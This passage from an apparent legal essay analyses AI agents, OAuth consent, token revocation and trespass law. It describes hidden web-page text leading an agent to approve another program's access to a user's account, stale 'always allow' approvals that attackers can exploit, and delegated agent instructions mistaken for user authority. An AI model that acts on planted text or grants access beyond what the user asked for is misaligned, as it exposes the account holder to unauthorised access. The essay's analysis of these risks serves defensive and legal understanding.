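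*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a way for a company's security software to ask a service to cancel all of a user's tokens at once. As of February it was only a draft. It would be a drastic remedy for someone unhappy with one agent, since it would also disconnect the user's calendar app and every other connected app.

The period between 10:00 and 10:50 is legally awkward. The user has done everything the email service offers and has ended the permission in any ordinary sense, but the notice went to the service, not to the AI company. A self-contained token keeps working, so the AI company gets no error message and may not know that the permission has ended. Graham thought notice "crucial" to trespass in *CompuServe*, and Amazon made sure Perplexity had notice by sending its letter there directly. On that approach, the AI company has an excuse for the 50 minutes. The rule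 on payments, which requires notice to reach the bank, does not help with email.

Under a better arrangement, the service would notify the AI company at 10:00, and the company would have to pass the message on to any agent it had brought in. The company could then no longer claim it didn't know, and any later request would be a clear case of staying after being told to leave. This would take little effort, since the service already knows which company holds the token.

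Approvals can also persist in the agent's own software. Suppose the user clicked "always allow" when the agent asked to send email while planning the trip. If the user reconnects the agent in March to do a tax return, it may still have that approval. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Consent Outlives Context* that approvals from earlier tasks can remain in force in later ones, where attackers can exploit them. In trespass law, permission given for a purpose ordinarily ends when that purpose does. For example, a neighbor who fed the cat during a family's holiday may not let himself in a month later, even if the family forgot to ask for the key back.

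### When the agent clicks "allow"

OAuth depends on the account holder seeing the consent screen and deciding whether to approve access. An AI agent working in a signed-in browser can see that screen and press the approve button itself. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) found that text on a web page can lead an AI agent to approve another program's access to its user's account. The service would record the approval as the user's own.

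Whether such a click counts as the user's consent should depend on what the user asked for. If the user said, "Connect my email to the airline's app and approve the request", the user consented by giving that instruction. The click carries out the user's decision, much as an assistant might press the button for an employer with a broken arm.

"Set up whatever you need for the trip" is less clear. The user has left some choices to the agent, and agency law would allow a human assistant to make reasonable ones. Access to the airline's booking records might be reasonable. Giving an unfamiliar travel app lasting access to the whole inbox probably is not, because that access covers far more than the trip and continues after it ends. An agent in that position ought to show the user the consent screen.

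If the user asked only for a summary of a web page and hidden text on the page made the agent approve the access, the user has not consented to that access at all. The person who planted the text is in no better position than Preston in *Douglas*.

The email service has a better argument than the attacker, because it received an approval from a signed-in session and could say that it reasonably understood this as consent. But Hardt requires services to ensure that a malicious program cannot get access "without the awareness and explicit consent" of the account holder. He also describes clickjacking, in which a malicious site lays a real but invisible consent screen over harmless-looking buttons. The user unknowingly clicks "authorize", and Hardt still says services should guard against this. If a person's click is not enough when the person did not know what it meant, a click that software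 made without the person's knowledge should not be enough either. As more people let AI agents use their browsers, it also becomes less reasonable for a service to assume that a click came from a person.

A similar confusion can arise between AI agents. When one agent gives part of its job to another, the second receives the instructions as if they came from the user, even if they were the first agent's own idea. Anthropic found that a reviewer looking only at the second agent would think every task was fully authorized, so auto mode checks the instructions when the first agent hands them over.

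A service can get stronger evidence that the user approved a request by asking for something the agent cannot easily supply, such as a fingerprint on the user's phone. This would suit requests for access to a whole inbox or for access that lasts months. Using it for every request would bring back consent fatigue, and people can give a fingerprint as absent-mindedly as they click.
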